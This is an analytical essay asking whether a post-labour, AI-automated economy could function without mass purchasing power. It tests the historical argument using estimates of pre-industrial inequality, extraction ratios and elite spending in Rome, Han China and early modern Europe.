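# Economies in which most people had little purchasing power, and what they imply for a post-labour economy

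## The question of who would buy the output, and the argument from history

A post-labour economy is one in which machines do nearly all production and wages are a negligible share of income. No country has such an economy, but the prospect has revived an old worry about who would buy the output. Most households pay for what they buy out of wages, so if machines took over the work, those households could no longer buy what the machines produced. One reply from economic history is that for most of the past few thousand years most people could buy very little, yet production continued, and landowners, courts and armies spent much of the surplus. How well this reply answers the worry depends on several claims that people tend to conflate, some about the past and others about what owners, meaning people who live mainly on property income, would do if they no longer had to hire anyone.

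### From Reuther to Reich

The best-known version of the worry is a joke attributed to Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers and, in the early 1950s, the CIO, the federation the union belonged to. As the story goes, Reuther was touring Ford's automated engine plant in Cleveland when a Ford employee asked how the union would collect dues from the machines. Reuther asked in return how Ford would get them to buy cars.

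In a later version, published in the Washington Post in 2013, Rutger Bregman gave the company's line to Henry Ford II and moved the scene to the 1960s. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, summarised the website Quote Investigator's findings on the early versions. The story originated with Reuther, who claimed that an exchange of this kind took place in the early 1950s, but with an unnamed manager ("a company official" in one telling). The earliest evidence is associated with a union conference on automation in November 1954. By March 1956 a writer for Time was already counting the story among the legends of automation, with a different opening line for the executive.

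The union's serious argument is easier to document. The magazine Computers and Automation (1955) reprinted a committee's report on automation to that same conference. In the foundry and engine divisions of one large car maker, the committee wrote, about 10,000 men now produced what had once taken more than 23,000, and only a large rise in total output had prevented widespread layoffs. It therefore warned that "increased productivity without increased total production is a formula for depression". Its remedy was to raise workers' buying power in step with what the factories could make, through higher wages and a guaranteed annual wage, which would pay workers for all fifty-two weeks. Reuther took the same fear to Congress in 1955. According to Time's *AUTOMATION*, his example was an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once required 117.

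The committee also relayed a forecast that American industry might be fully automated within a decade, which did not happen. Alexander (2026) recounts in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that manufacturing employment in the United States peaked only in 1979, near 19.6 million, and then fell to about 11.5 million by 2010. Economists attribute the fall to trade and rising productivity as well as automation. Cars kept selling throughout because people in general still earned wages somewhere. In a post-labour economy, by definition, they would not. The union's remedy would also be lost, since a union wins higher pay by threatening to withhold labour that the company needs.

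In a July 2026 column, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich put the question to the AI industry (Reich, 2026). AI deals totalled about $3.2 trillion in the first half of the year, 45 percent more than a year earlier. These deals depend on there being customers, but Reich expects AI to destroy millions of the jobs that give those customers an income. He argues that shorter working weeks would not help, because employers will pay four days' wages for a four-day week. If profits go to fewer and fewer owners, everyone else has less money to buy what the machines can make. Reich lists several ways of sharing the gains, including wealth taxes that pay for health and child care, a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays each citizen a dividend, and a universal basic income financed by taxes on the largest corporations' profits. He hopes that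 AI companies might provide some of the political will for such measures once their leaders see how much they need a public that can afford to buy.

That hope runs into a difficulty even if Reich is right about demand. A firm that replaces its workers saves all of their wages and loses only the small part that they used to spend on its goods. Other firms bear the rest of the loss. Alexander points out that the risk doesn't appear on any single company's books, only when the books of all companies are added together. Economists have since built formal models of firms that destroy their own demand in this way, and an executive who fully understands the problem still gains by automating.

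### How far off a post-labour economy is

In late 2026 most working households still live on wages, though AI systems have moved quickly into some kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Employment has changed much less. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Automation of physical work is further behind. Tesla says it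 has begun production of its Optimus robot, and Agility Robotics reports more than $300 million in orders for its own machines, but humanoid robots are, in Alexander's words, "mostly still performing". The question of who would buy the output therefore concerns an economy that is possible but does not yet exist.

### What counts as demand

Purchasing power is what a person can buy with their income and wealth at current prices. It can rise while income stays the same if prices fall, so cheap machine-made goods would soften a cut in wages, but they would not help someone with no income or savings.

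Add up all spending on an economy's output, by households, firms, the state and foreigners, and the sum is aggregate demand. Mao (2025), in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, starts from the textbook formula, which in symbols is

Y = C + I + G + NX

Here Y is total output, C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, and NX is exports minus imports, which is zero for the world as a whole. Consumption is spending on things people want for their own sake, such as dinners and holidays. Investment is spending on things used to produce more, such as machines, buildings and data centres.

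Reich's worry is about the part of C that comes from wage earners. Under the formula, other spending could take its place if owners consumed more, firms invested more, or the state bought more, but the formula gives no reason to expect that they will. The AI companies' main customers are other businesses, as a blogger observes in *If AI Steals Everyone’s Jobs, Who Will Buy the Products?* (May 2026), but this does little to answer the worry. When a bank rents an AI model to answer its customers' letters, it buys an input, and the cost goes into the price of banking services, which still need buyers.

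In an invented example, an estate of 100 peasant families harvests 1,000 sacks of grain a year, after setting seed aside. Each family needs 7 sacks to stay alive and able to work, which is its subsistence minimum, so together they need 700. The surplus, meaning total income minus what it takes to keep everyone at the subsistence minimum, is 300 sacks. The lord takes 250 of these as rent and spends them on guards, masons and a tailor. Each family keeps only half a sack beyond its subsistence minimum, so hardly anyone on the estate has enough purchasing power to attract a merchant. The whole harvest is still used, because the families eat most of it and the lord spends the rest.

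### The argument from history

Reuther's joke and Reich's column suggest that an economy cannot keep running unless most people can buy what it makes. Stated in full, the historical argument against this claim has five premises.

1. In agrarian societies most people had almost nothing to spend beyond subsistence.
2. The spending of owners and the state directed the rest of what those societies produced.
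3. Such societies lasted for centuries.
4. An automated economy could likewise sell its output to owners and the state, or reinvest it, without mass buyers.
5. Most people would be kept alive, as peasants were.

The first three claims are about the past, and evidence can settle them at least roughly. If they are true, they refute the claim that no economy can work without mass purchasing power, since one long-lived counterexample is enough. But an economy that has built its factories, shops and suburbs for a mass market might still fall into a deep slump while it shifts to serving a few buyers, even if the resulting economy could in principle sustain itself.

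Premise 4 extends the argument from the past to the future, and it needs separate support. If machines brought in the same 1,000 sacks on the invented estate with no peasants at work, the owner would have to find a use for all 1,000 (ignoring the machines' running costs), whereas the lord of the old estate had to find a use for 250. Many rich people in the past disposed of a surplus, but the owners of a fully automated economy would have to dispose of practically everything it produced, and at modern levels of output.

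Defenders of premise 4 reply that buyers need not be human. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2026) calls the usual question of who would buy the output a fallacy, arguing that demand has no value in itself. Lions would eat any spare food they were given, but they would give nothing in return, and people trade to get something back. An AI company can consume electricity, work for other companies and spend the proceeds on growing, without any human taking part. A commenter on the essay suggested that robots could build yachts for billionaires. The first future is driven by investment and the second by luxury consumption, and premise 4 needs only one of them, or some mixture, to be workable.

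Mao reaches a similar position more tentatively. Investment-led booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China all ended, Mao argues, because firms stop investing when investment is no longer profitable. It stayed profitable for as long as it did because people used the new goods to become more productive. Cars, for example, raised output in other trades by making workers mobile. If AI systems could take over that role and spread gains from one field to the next, Mao argues, companies could trade mainly with one another and the consumer market would become a minor one. That is a large assumption, and agrarian history offers little evidence about it.

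### Why premise 5 stands apart

The first four premises do not imply the fifth. In the invented estate, the 700 sacks that kept the peasants alive were a cost of production, because a lord who let the families starve would have no harvest the next year. Once machines bring in the crop, the owner gets nothing in return for the same 700 sacks, and whoever eats them depends on a gift, a tax or a share in the property.

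Peasants mostly fed themselves from land they worked, and supported the lord as well, so the phrase "kept alive, as peasants were" is misleading in suggesting that lords provided for them. Their protection, so far as they had any, came from access to land and the usefulness of their labour. A person without property in a post-labour economy would have neither. Even in the past this protection was limited, and tenants could lose their land when landlords found a more profitable use for it.

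Several writers who accept premise 4 therefore reject premise 5. cousin_it compares the future of humans to that of the native creatures in Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. A creature that offers a bundle of twigs to keep its water supply is refused, because the factory can turn the water into goods worth far more. The comparison illustrates how people with nothing valuable to sell can be outbid for land, water and energy even while total output grows rapidly. Mao doubts that even the owners would be safe for long, since owning shares depends on people agreeing to respect that ownership.

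Others accept the analogy with the past and find it grim. A commentator in Daily Kos' *The outsourcing of governmental services is the road to tyranny* (2025) expects the owners of AI to become the equivalent of medieval lords, with everyone else "grateful for whatever subsistence the lords choose to allow". This is a weak form of premise 5, in which people survive at the owners' discretion.

One popular argument for premise 5 fails if premise 4 is true. The blog post *If AI Steals Everyone's Jobs, Who Will Buy the Products?* predicts that governments will pay people just enough to keep consuming, "because the system needs demand to keep moving". Under premise 4, the system doesn't need that demand. Suppose the state taxes owners 100 and gives the money to people who spend it on the owners' goods. The owners as a group get their 100 back but have given up the goods. A maker of cheap food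 may still come out ahead if makers of yachts pay most of the tax, so some owners could favour the scheme even though owners as a whole lose by it. Anyone who uses history to answer the worry about demand therefore can't also use Reich's appeal to the companies' self-interest as a reason to expect owners to share.

People might still receive an income for other reasons. Voters could demand transfers (income paid without work in return), as they already do with pensions. Owners might fear unrest or not want people to starve, and in a very productive economy subsistence could take only a small share of total output. These reasons all depend on politics and motive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI might bring superabundance and great freedom, but explores a tail risk (an unlikely and very bad outcome) in which human-level AI radically concentrates the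 world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. In that case, the owners' wealth would grow while other people lost the power to vote themselves a share of it.

### Three questions in one

"Would the economy survive?" can mean at least three things: that production continues, that production grows, or that most people live decently. Premises 1 to 4 bear mainly on whether production continues. A society that lasts for centuries may hardly grow at all, so premise 3 is no evidence about growth, and the case for fast growth without mass consumers has to rest on investment and technology instead. For living standards, the precedent is almost a warning, because a peasant at the subsistence minimum had little beyond what kept him alive. Even if premise 5 were certain, it would establish survival but not whether most people would live decently.

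Almost any combination of answers is possible. In cousin_it's future, production continues and grows very fast, and people get pushed off the land. A slump of the kind the union feared in 1954 would cut output while leaving the factories intact, and how people fared would depend on relief. An automated economy might also stop growing and still keep everyone in comfort, if its owners or voters chose to divide the output that way.

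## How poor most people were, and how much the rich took

The first premise, that most people in agrarian societies had almost nothing to spend beyond subsistence, rests on indirect evidence because governments almost never surveyed household incomes before the twentieth century. Much of this evidence comes from social tables, which list a society's classes with the size and average income of each. Gregory King's famous table for England and Wales in 1688 has 31 classes, from vagrants to lords. For many other societies, modern historians have had to build the tables from surviving records.

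Modalsli (2011), in *Inequality and growth in the very long run*, reprints a table of incomes in Byzantium around the year 1000. Tenants made up 37% of the population and received 3.5 nomismata (gold coins) per person a year. Farmers made up another 52% and received 3.8 each, while nobles made up 0.5% and received 350 each. These figures imply that tenants and farmers together received about 52% of all income and nobles about 28%.

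Economists usually summarise such a table with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 100%, when one person has all the income. Byzantium's was about 41%, close to that of the United States in 2000. But the two situations were very different, because Byzantium was so poor that it could not have been much more unequal without people starving.

### The most unequal a poor society can be

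Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, turned this observation into a formula. Let s be the subsistence minimum and let mean income be a times s. A fraction e of the population forms the elite, and everyone else gets exactly s. The elite divides what remains, so its average income is

y = s(a − 1 + e) / e

When there are only two classes, the Gini coefficient is the gap between their average incomes, multiplied by each class's share of the population and divided by mean income:

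G = e(1 − e)(y − s) / (as)

Substituting for y gives

G = (1 − e)(a − 1) / a

As the elite shrinks towards a single person, e approaches zero and the maximum Gini approaches (a − 1)/a, which is also the surplus as a share of total income. If mean income is twice subsistence, half of all income is surplus and the Gini cannot exceed 50. The inequality possibility frontier is the curve of these maximum values plotted against mean income.

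Milanovic and colleagues give the example of a society of 100 people with a subsistence minimum of 10 per person and a total income of 1,050. Ninety-nine people get 10 each, or 990 in all, which leaves 60 for the hundredth. The Gini is only 4.7, even though one person gets all the income above subsistence. If total income rises to 2,000 and the 99 still get 10 each, the rich person gets 1,010 and the Gini rises to 49.5.

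Dividing a society's actual Gini by this maximum gives its extraction ratio. On the invented estate with 100 peasant families, the lord took 250 of the 300 surplus sacks. Counting the lord's household as the 101st, the Gini is about 24 and the maximum about 29, so the extraction ratio is 83%, the same as the lord's share of the surplus. The two figures match this closely only because the estate has two classes. Where merchants, officials and rich farmers also hold some of the surplus, the ratio measures how close inequality came to its maximum but does not directly give the elite's share.

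The frontier assumes that the elite, like the lord of the estate, needs everyone else alive to work.

### Twenty-eight societies

Milanovic and colleagues applied the method to 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in 14 CE to British India in 1947. They used social tables for 18 of them, and occupational censuses, tax records and a spending survey for the rest. They set subsistence at $300 per person per year in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Mean incomes ranged from about 1.5 to 6.8 times that amount.

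The extraction ratio averaged 76.8%. Some of the results, with the United Kingdom in 1999 for comparison, were as follows.

| Society | Mean income, in multiples of $300 | Gini | Maximum Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 75% |
| Byzantium, about 1000 | 1.8 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 45.0 | 78.8 | 57% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 43.4 | 113% |
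| New Spain, about 1790 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 106% |
| Kingdom of Naples, 1811 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 52.9 | 54% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 24.5 | 44.4 | 55% |
| United Kingdom, 1999 | 66 | 37.4 | 98.4 | 38% |

Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* describes inequality in many of these societies as being as high as it could have been. That is fair for Byzantium but not for China or Naples, and the average was well below the frontier, at 77% of the maximum possible inequality.

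A ratio above 100% means that estimated inequality is beyond the frontier, the most a society can normally sustain. This may be an error, since the ratio comes out too high if the researcher overstates inequality, understates mean income or sets subsistence too high. But a society can also exceed the frontier for a while, because people can live below subsistence by borrowing or selling what they own. Milanovic and colleagues suspect that some people in Mughal India and New Spain died of hunger, forced labour or lack of shelter. A society might even stay beyond the frontier for generations. Modalsli cites evidence that poor families in pre-industrial England did not, on average, have enough surviving children to replace themselves, while richer families had more than enough, so some of their descendants steadily moved down into the places of the poor.

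Mughal India's extraction ratio may exceed 100% only because of how its Gini was estimated. Its social table has only four classes, and the Gini of 48.9 includes an allowance for inequality within each class. Without that allowance, the Gini is 38.5 and the extraction ratio falls to about 89%. New Spain's table has only three classes, but the allowance makes little difference there, and the ratio is above 100% with or without it.

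Milanovic and colleagues class both societies as colonies, along with the other two whose ratios reached 100%, the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927. *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies* (Milanovic, 2018) used a larger set of 41 social tables and found strong evidence that colonial elites extracted more, and that ratios were lower in densely populated and less urban countries.

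### What has changed since

Average inequality has changed little. The mean Gini of the 28 societies was 45.7, against 41.1 for the modern countries on roughly the same territory. The differences within each group are many times larger than the gap between the averages. But the extraction ratio fell from about 77% to about 44%. It was near 40% in the United States in 2000 and below 28% in Sweden.

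The extraction ratio fell mainly because the surplus grew. In England this began well before industrialisation. Between 1290 and 1688 England's Gini rose from 36.7 to 45.0, but its extraction ratio fell from 69% to 57%, because mean income more than doubled and the maximum possible Gini rose faster than the actual one. By 1801 the ratio was back up to 61%. Irarrazaval (2026), who extends the method from Ginis to the income share of the top 1%, puts the subsistence floor at 65% of income in 1820 and 11% in 2022. By the formula above, that would raise the maximum Gini from 35 to 89.

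A modern country can therefore be as unequal as an ancient empire while most of its people live far above subsistence and keep its shops in business with their spending. By the same arithmetic, a rich society could become much more unequal than any in the historical sample without anyone falling below subsistence.

### Rome, Han China and the Aztecs

Social tables for whole empires hide differences between regions. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025) tried to account for these differences in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, which covers Rome around 165 CE and China in 2 CE. They divided an estimate of each empire's total income among its regions, assuming that more urban parts of the Roman Empire and more densely populated parts of China were richer. Then they built a social table for each region and combined the tables.

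They could draw on earlier estimates of the incomes of Roman senators, equestrians and town councillors. No similar estimates existed for China, so they assumed that 1.5% of Han households belonged to the elite and that elite wealth followed a power law, in which the number of people falls at a regular rate as fortunes get larger. They assumed that elite fortunes ranged from a million to a billion coins. The lower limit was the fortune at which the Han state had at one time forced families to move to the capital region.

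| | Rome, about 165 CE | Han China, 2 CE | Aztec Empire, about 1492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income, 1990 dollars | 900 | 750 | 690 |
| Income share of top 1% | 19% | 26% | 42% |
| Income share of bottom half | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Gini | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| Extraction ratio | 69% | 80% | 89% |

The bottom half did about equally badly in the Roman, Han and Aztec empires, and the large differences are at the very top. The top 5% received 37% of income in Rome and 42% in Han China. The Aztec figures come from earlier research by Alfani and another colleague, and are based on much sparser written records.

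Alfani and colleagues also varied their main assumptions within the range that other historians would accept. In 95% of cases, the extraction ratio was between 62% and 69% for Rome and between 71% and 100% for Han China. Han China was therefore probably more extractive than Rome, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Did inequality bring empires down?

Alfani and colleagues argue from these estimates that inequality made empires fragile, which matters for the third premise, that such societies lasted for centuries. Their clearest case is the Aztec Empire, where the provinces that suffered the heaviest extraction were the ones that rebelled and joined the Spanish. In China, a high official, Wang Mang, took the throne in 9 CE, a few years after the date of their estimates. He tried to reduce inequality in landholding, but the great landowning families and their relatives in local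 office resisted. Peasant revolts followed, and the regime fell in 23 CE. Historians usually attribute its fall to its failure to cope with famines and floods, but Alfani and colleagues argue that extraction had already left parts of the country less able to withstand such disasters.

That is plausible, but observing three empires once each is not enough to separate the effect of inequality from those of bad harvests, a disputed succession or a foreign invasion. The Han dynasty returned in 25 CE and ruled for almost two more centuries. Byzantium had an extraction ratio of 94% around the year 1000, yet it survived, though shrinking, until 1453. Alfani and colleagues call it speculative to extend the argument to the final falls of the Han and western Roman empires. Discover's headline, *Income Inequality May Have Caused the Collapse of the Roman Empire*, nearly reverses the study's findings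 about Rome. The study presents Rome as more equal and stable than the other two empires.

### How far to trust the numbers

Everything above depends on estimates of mean income, and for the ancient world these are little more than informed guesses. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* traces a standard set of Roman figures to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had a single wheat price for all of Egypt from the mid-first to the mid-second century, and three sources for unskilled workers' wages. Milanovic and colleagues took their income figures from the economist Angus Maddison. The historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

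An error in mean income changes the extraction ratio most where people were poorest, because the frontier is steepest there. If Byzantines were a quarter richer than the table assumes and their Gini was the same, their ratio falls from 94% to about 75%. The choice of subsistence level also affects the poorest societies most. Milanovic and colleagues chose $300 as a bare physical minimum, while Maddison's own figure of $400 allows for somewhat more. At $400, England's ratio in 1688 rises only from 57% to about 63%, but Byzantium's rises from 94% to about 165%. Alfani and colleagues describe living standards in multiples of $400 but calculate extraction from the $300 floor. If they used $400 for both, Rome's ratio would be about 83% and Han China's about 103%.

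The tables also leave out much of the inequality inside classes. Milanovic and colleagues assumed that every member of a higher class was richer than every member of a lower one, so no farmer in Byzantium was poorer than any tenant, although the two groups' average incomes were only 9% apart. Modalsli instead let incomes within each class vary about as much as they do within occupations in modern censuses. This raised Byzantium's Gini from 41 to 64 and that of China in 1880, whose table has three classes, from 24 to 56. These figures are probably too high, since the method puts many people below subsistence, but when Modalsli ruled that out, inequality was still higher than class averages alone would imply. About nine in ten pairs of societies kept the same order when ranked by inequality.

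Estimates can differ even for a single kingdom. The Naples figure of 54% in 1811 relies on a tax census that sorted people into fixed income brackets. According to *Long term trends in income and wealth inequality in southern Italy* (2024), inequality in Apulia, a region of the same kingdom, was about as high around 1750 as it could be without pushing much of the population below subsistence.

### How much most people had left over

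Testing the first premise requires the incomes of the largest classes, because a high extraction ratio does not by itself prove that most people were poor. In Byzantium, tenants averaged almost exactly the $300 minimum and farmers about 9% above it. Together they were 89% of the population, so the premise fits well there. It fits Han China nearly as well, with 61% of the people in a class that averaged 1.03 times the $400 minimum and another 14% below it.

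Other economies fit the description of a poor majority less closely. The largest Roman class, 57% of the population, averaged 1.34 times the $400 minimum. In France in 1788, day labourers and servants had incomes of $312 a head, barely above the physical minimum, but they were only 36% of the population. English labourers in the 1440s earned several times subsistence, according to the wage evidence Clark cited against Maddison. By 1688, the average income in England was nearly five times the $300 minimum.

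Even these incomes are partly assumptions. Alfani and colleagues took the share of Romans living at bare physical subsistence, 16%, from the middle of an earlier range. They then subtracted the incomes of the poorest, the army and the elite from total income and divided the rest among the ordinary and middling classes. If the total is too low, the whole error therefore lowers the estimated incomes of these classes, who are the people the premise is about.

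The archaeologist Kim Bowes thinks historians have underestimated how much ordinary Romans consumed. *When Kuznets Went to Rome* (Bowes, 2021) criticises the methods used to estimate Roman output and inequality, and calls for evidence from individual households instead. In the interview *Kim Bowes on the Economic Lives of Rome's Ninety Percent* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), she describes ordinary Romans buying a variety of clothes, shoes and tableware that is hard to reconcile with living close to hunger. Her book *Surviving Rome*, reviewed for the International Monetary Fund in *History's Earliest Hustlers* (Owen, 2025), explains that people on low incomes consumed so much by borrowing, pawning their possessions and spending future earnings in advance. Credit lets people buy things sooner, but over a lifetime it doesn't let them spend more than they earn. If the finds are typical, either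 Roman incomes were higher than the tables suggest or everyday goods were cheap.

The tables of Alfani and colleagues are consistent with some such customers. The richest 1% of Romans received about a third of all income above the $400 minimum, but the ordinary classes, some 70% of the population, received about a quarter of it. In Han China the richest 1% received more than half and the ordinary classes only about 9%. A typical Roman had only $136 a year above the minimum, but more than 40 million people had about that much.

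## Who bought what in agrarian economies

The second premise of the historical argument is that the spending of owners and the state directed whatever agrarian societies produced beyond subsistence. In *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, Scheidel and Friesen (2009) estimate that the Roman Empire's total income in the mid-second century was close to 20 billion sesterces a year, worth about 50 million tons of wheat, for some 70 million people. They estimate that roughly a fifth of this income went to the richest 1.5% of households, another fifth to a middle group of about 10%, and little more than 5% to the state and the towns. More than half went to everyone else, most of whom lived close to subsistence, so the poor majority consumed most of what the empire produced.

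No ancient source records the elite's total income, so Scheidel and Friesen estimated it through what they call "controlled conjecture". They assumed that between 215,600 and 290,600 households owned at least 100,000 sesterces, the conventional requirement for a town councillor, and tried different rates at which the number of households might fall each time wealth doubled. If the number fell by half, the largest fortune would have been 16.4 billion sesterces, most of a year's income for the whole empire. If it fell by three-quarters, the largest would have been only 64 million. A fall of two-thirds gives a largest fortune of about 250 million, which fits the historical record much better, and puts elite income at between 3.2 and 4.3 billion sesterces a year.

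### Spending beyond subsistence

Scheidel and Friesen also divided income into layers, much as an income tax does. The bottom layer covers subsistence, which they set at 390 kilograms of wheat per person a year, including an allowance for clothes, fuel and shelter. The middle layer runs from there to 2.4 times subsistence, their threshold for a respectable standard of living. The top layer is everything above that. The ranges in the table come from two scenarios, one in which people outside the elite did badly and one in which they did better.

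| | Elite (about 1.5% of people) | Middling (about 6–12%) | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income | 17–26% | 16–27% | 56–58% |
| All income above subsistence | 38–57% | 28–47% | 15–16% |
| Middle layer only | 6–11% | 40–52% | 42–49% |
| Top layer only | 56–76% | 24–44% | none |

The elite's share of spending beyond subsistence was large because of what it spent in the top layer. In the middle layer, which Scheidel and Friesen associate with goods such as meat, wine, oil, glassware and textiles, the elite accounted for about a tenth of spending at most, because there were so few of them. A very rich man could buy better meat than a shopkeeper but could not eat hundreds of times as much. A potter who made plain tableware sold mainly to people of modest means, while a marble-cutter depended on the rich.

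The newer estimates by Alfani and colleagues, for about 165 CE, give a similar picture. The arithmetic that follows is not theirs, though it uses their figures. Let m be mean income in multiples of the subsistence minimum, p a group's share of the population and q its share of income. The group's share of all income above subsistence is then

(qm − p) / (m − 1)

Mean income was 2.25 times the minimum. The richest 5% had 37% of income, so their share of the surplus above that minimum was (0.37 × 2.25 − 0.05) / 1.25, or about 63%. The poorest half had 25% of income but about 5% of the surplus. The 45% in between had the remaining 32%.

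These percentages depend on the subsistence minimum, which is set here at $400. 16% of Romans lived below it, which lowers the total for the poorest half. Counting only people above the minimum raises that half's share to 8 or 9%. With the bare physical minimum of $300, the richest 5% had 53% of the surplus and the poorest half about 12%. The calculation also assumes that people spent all their income. Some rich Romans saved, although those who used their savings to buy land only passed the money on to another landowner.

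On any of these figures, a small minority bought at least half of what Rome produced beyond necessities. In that sense the elite drove demand, and its tastes determined how the empire used much of the land and labour not needed for subsistence. But the other 95% of Romans had 63% of all income, so the elite did not consume most of the output. It also was not the main customer of every trade.

### Food that nobody bought

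The poor majority grew or made much of what they consumed rather than buying it. Peasants ate a large part of their own harvest, and many families wove their own cloth. *How Did the Feudal Economy Work?* (Wickham, 2021) describes peasants as the vast majority of the world's people from the Neolithic until the twentieth century. Even those who sold a good deal made sure of their own food first, and hardly any grew crops only for sale and bought their food.

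This explains how a small elite could dominate trade while consuming a modest part of the output. On the invented estate, the lord received a quarter of the harvest, but a visiting merchant would have done five-sixths of his business with the lord because the families had only 50 sacks to trade. Nobody had to buy the 700 sacks that kept the families alive. In a post-labour economy, most people would not grow their own food, so the question of who would buy the output would arise.

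According to Wickham, archaeologists consistently find less exchange in the regions of early medieval Europe where lords were weaker. Peasants who were free of lords tended to eat most of their surplus, and most demand for craft goods and for food from elsewhere came from lords and their followers. Exchange was busiest in northern Francia, where lords were strong. Rich farmland could have attracted both lords and merchants, so the pattern does not prove that lords' spending created the trade. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that trade at that time depended mainly on peasant customers.

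### How an owner's tastes reached the fields

A lord who runs his own estate can order his workers to plant vines. It is less obvious how landowners could direct production once tenants chose their own crops. The Irish-born banker Richard Cantillon worked through this problem in *Essai sur la nature du commerce en général*, probably written between 1730 and 1734 and published posthumously in 1755.

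Cantillon asks the reader to imagine one large estate as if there were no other in the world. The owner runs it himself. Part of the land has to grow corn for the labourers, craftsmen and overseers, and part has to feed the animals that supply their clothing and food. The owner can use the rest as he likes, for example for parks, vineyards or meadows for his riding horses. Cantillon reckons that 25 working adults can supply 100 with the necessities of life, so the owner has people to spare for this.

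Next, the owner tires of the trouble and leases the land to his overseers, who become tenant farmers. The overseers of the craftsmen become independent masters, and everyone starts to trade in silver. The labourers get a third of the produce, the farmers keep a third, and the owner takes the last third as a money rent. No one gives orders about planting any more, but if people want the same things as before, the land returns to the same uses. If the farmers sow too much corn and keep too few sheep, corn becomes cheap and wool expensive, and farmers with a lot of corn to sell cannot pay their rent. The next year they sow less corn and keep more sheep, and they keep adjusting until their produce roughly matches what people consume.

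Then the owner's tastes change, and he dismisses some servants and buys more horses. Corn gets cheaper because there are fewer people to feed, hay gets more expensive because there are more horses, and the farmers turn cornfields into pasture without anyone telling them to. The servants have to leave the estate, and so do the craftsmen and labourers whose work supported those servants. Cantillon calls the owner "the principal agent" in such changes because the owner has a third of the produce to spend as he pleases. Labourers who live from day to day change their habits only when they have to, and the more comfortable farmers and craftsmen copy the lords.

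Owners' tastes could therefore determine how many people the land supported. Cantillon estimated that a man who lived on bread, garlic and roots, drank water and wore hemp and wooden shoes needed the produce of an acre and a half. A man who had meat every day, some beer or wine, woollen clothes, leather shoes and a bed needed four to five. A carriage horse or hunting horse often needed three or four acres, enough for two of the poor men. Transporting luxuries also used land. The horses that carried wine from Burgundy to Paris and the people who looked after them needed more land than the vines and the people who made the wine.

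The owner spends as much as before, so the farmer who grows hay for the owner's horses has a buyer, just as he did when he grew corn for the servants. There is no shortage of demand, but the land feeds fewer people. In cousin_it's imagined future, machines outbid people for water and energy in much the same way.

Foreign trade could have the same effect. Cantillon imagines a Polish nobleman who receives a third of his land's produce as rent and spends half of it on Dutch cloth and linen. A sixth of the produce then leaves Poland as corn, wool and hemp, and supports people in Holland. If the farmers copy their lord's taste for foreign goods, that share rises to about a third. Cantillon wanted Polish nobles to buy Polish manufactures instead, even if they were bad at first, so that the land would support Polish craftsmen. Poland's grain exports did expand greatly in the early modern period,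 and Wickham finds that the gains went mostly to lords, who had tightened their hold over the peasants.

Cantillon's account partly assumes what premise 2 asserts, which limits its support for the premise. *Double Trouble* (Grieve 2016) explains that bargaining power in Cantillon's economy leaves the landless majority with a bare customary living. If only landowners have much to spend freely, their tastes must decide what happens to the surplus. But Cantillon's own figures give other buyers a larger role. He supposes that half the population lives in cities, and that farmers spend a sixth of the land's produce on city goods while owners spend a third of it there, so farmers provide a third of the cities' income. He also estimates that a peasant in Middlesex, the county around London, consumes the produce of five to eight acres, far more than a bare living.

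Cantillon's account of population also assumes that a given area of land can yield only so much. He noted that coal saved England several million acres that would otherwise have had to grow timber, but he treated this as a special case. If better farming or new sources of energy raise output fast enough, a landowner can keep horses without displacing anyone.

François Quesnay, a physician at the court of Louis XV, showed how rent circulates in a table of payments, the *Tableau économique* (1758). In a later version, farmers produce goods worth 5 billion livres, keep 2 billion for their own use, and pay landowners 2 billion in rent. The landowners spend half of the rent on food from the farmers and half on goods from craftsmen. The craftsmen sell another 1 billion of goods to the farmers, and spend their 2 billion in income on food and raw materials from the farmers. The farmers have taken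 in 3 billion and spent 1 billion, which leaves 2 billion for the next year's rent. They can keep paying rent only because the landowners keep spending it. But even in Quesnay's figures, the landowners buy only half of what the craftsmen sell, and 40% of farm output is never sold.

### The state and its soldiers

Premise 2 counts the state among the buyers, and the Roman state bought mainly for its army. According to Alfani and colleagues, taxes took about 5–7% of the empire's output, and about two-thirds of public spending went to the military, which had some 380,000 men. The surplus was a little over half of all income, so taxes equalled 9–13% of the surplus, much less than the richest 5% had to spend. Scheidel and Friesen conclude that ordinary civilians bought far more meat, wine, pots and textiles than the army did.

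State spending mattered more in particular places than in the economy as a whole. Rome collected taxes in rich inland provinces and spent much of the money on legions at the frontiers, so a garrison could be the largest customer in a poor region. The state also gave free grain or bread to hundreds of thousands of people in the city of Rome. Han China kept fewer professional soldiers but employed about 130,000 officials. The highest-paid officials were concentrated around the capital, as was much of the state's spending.

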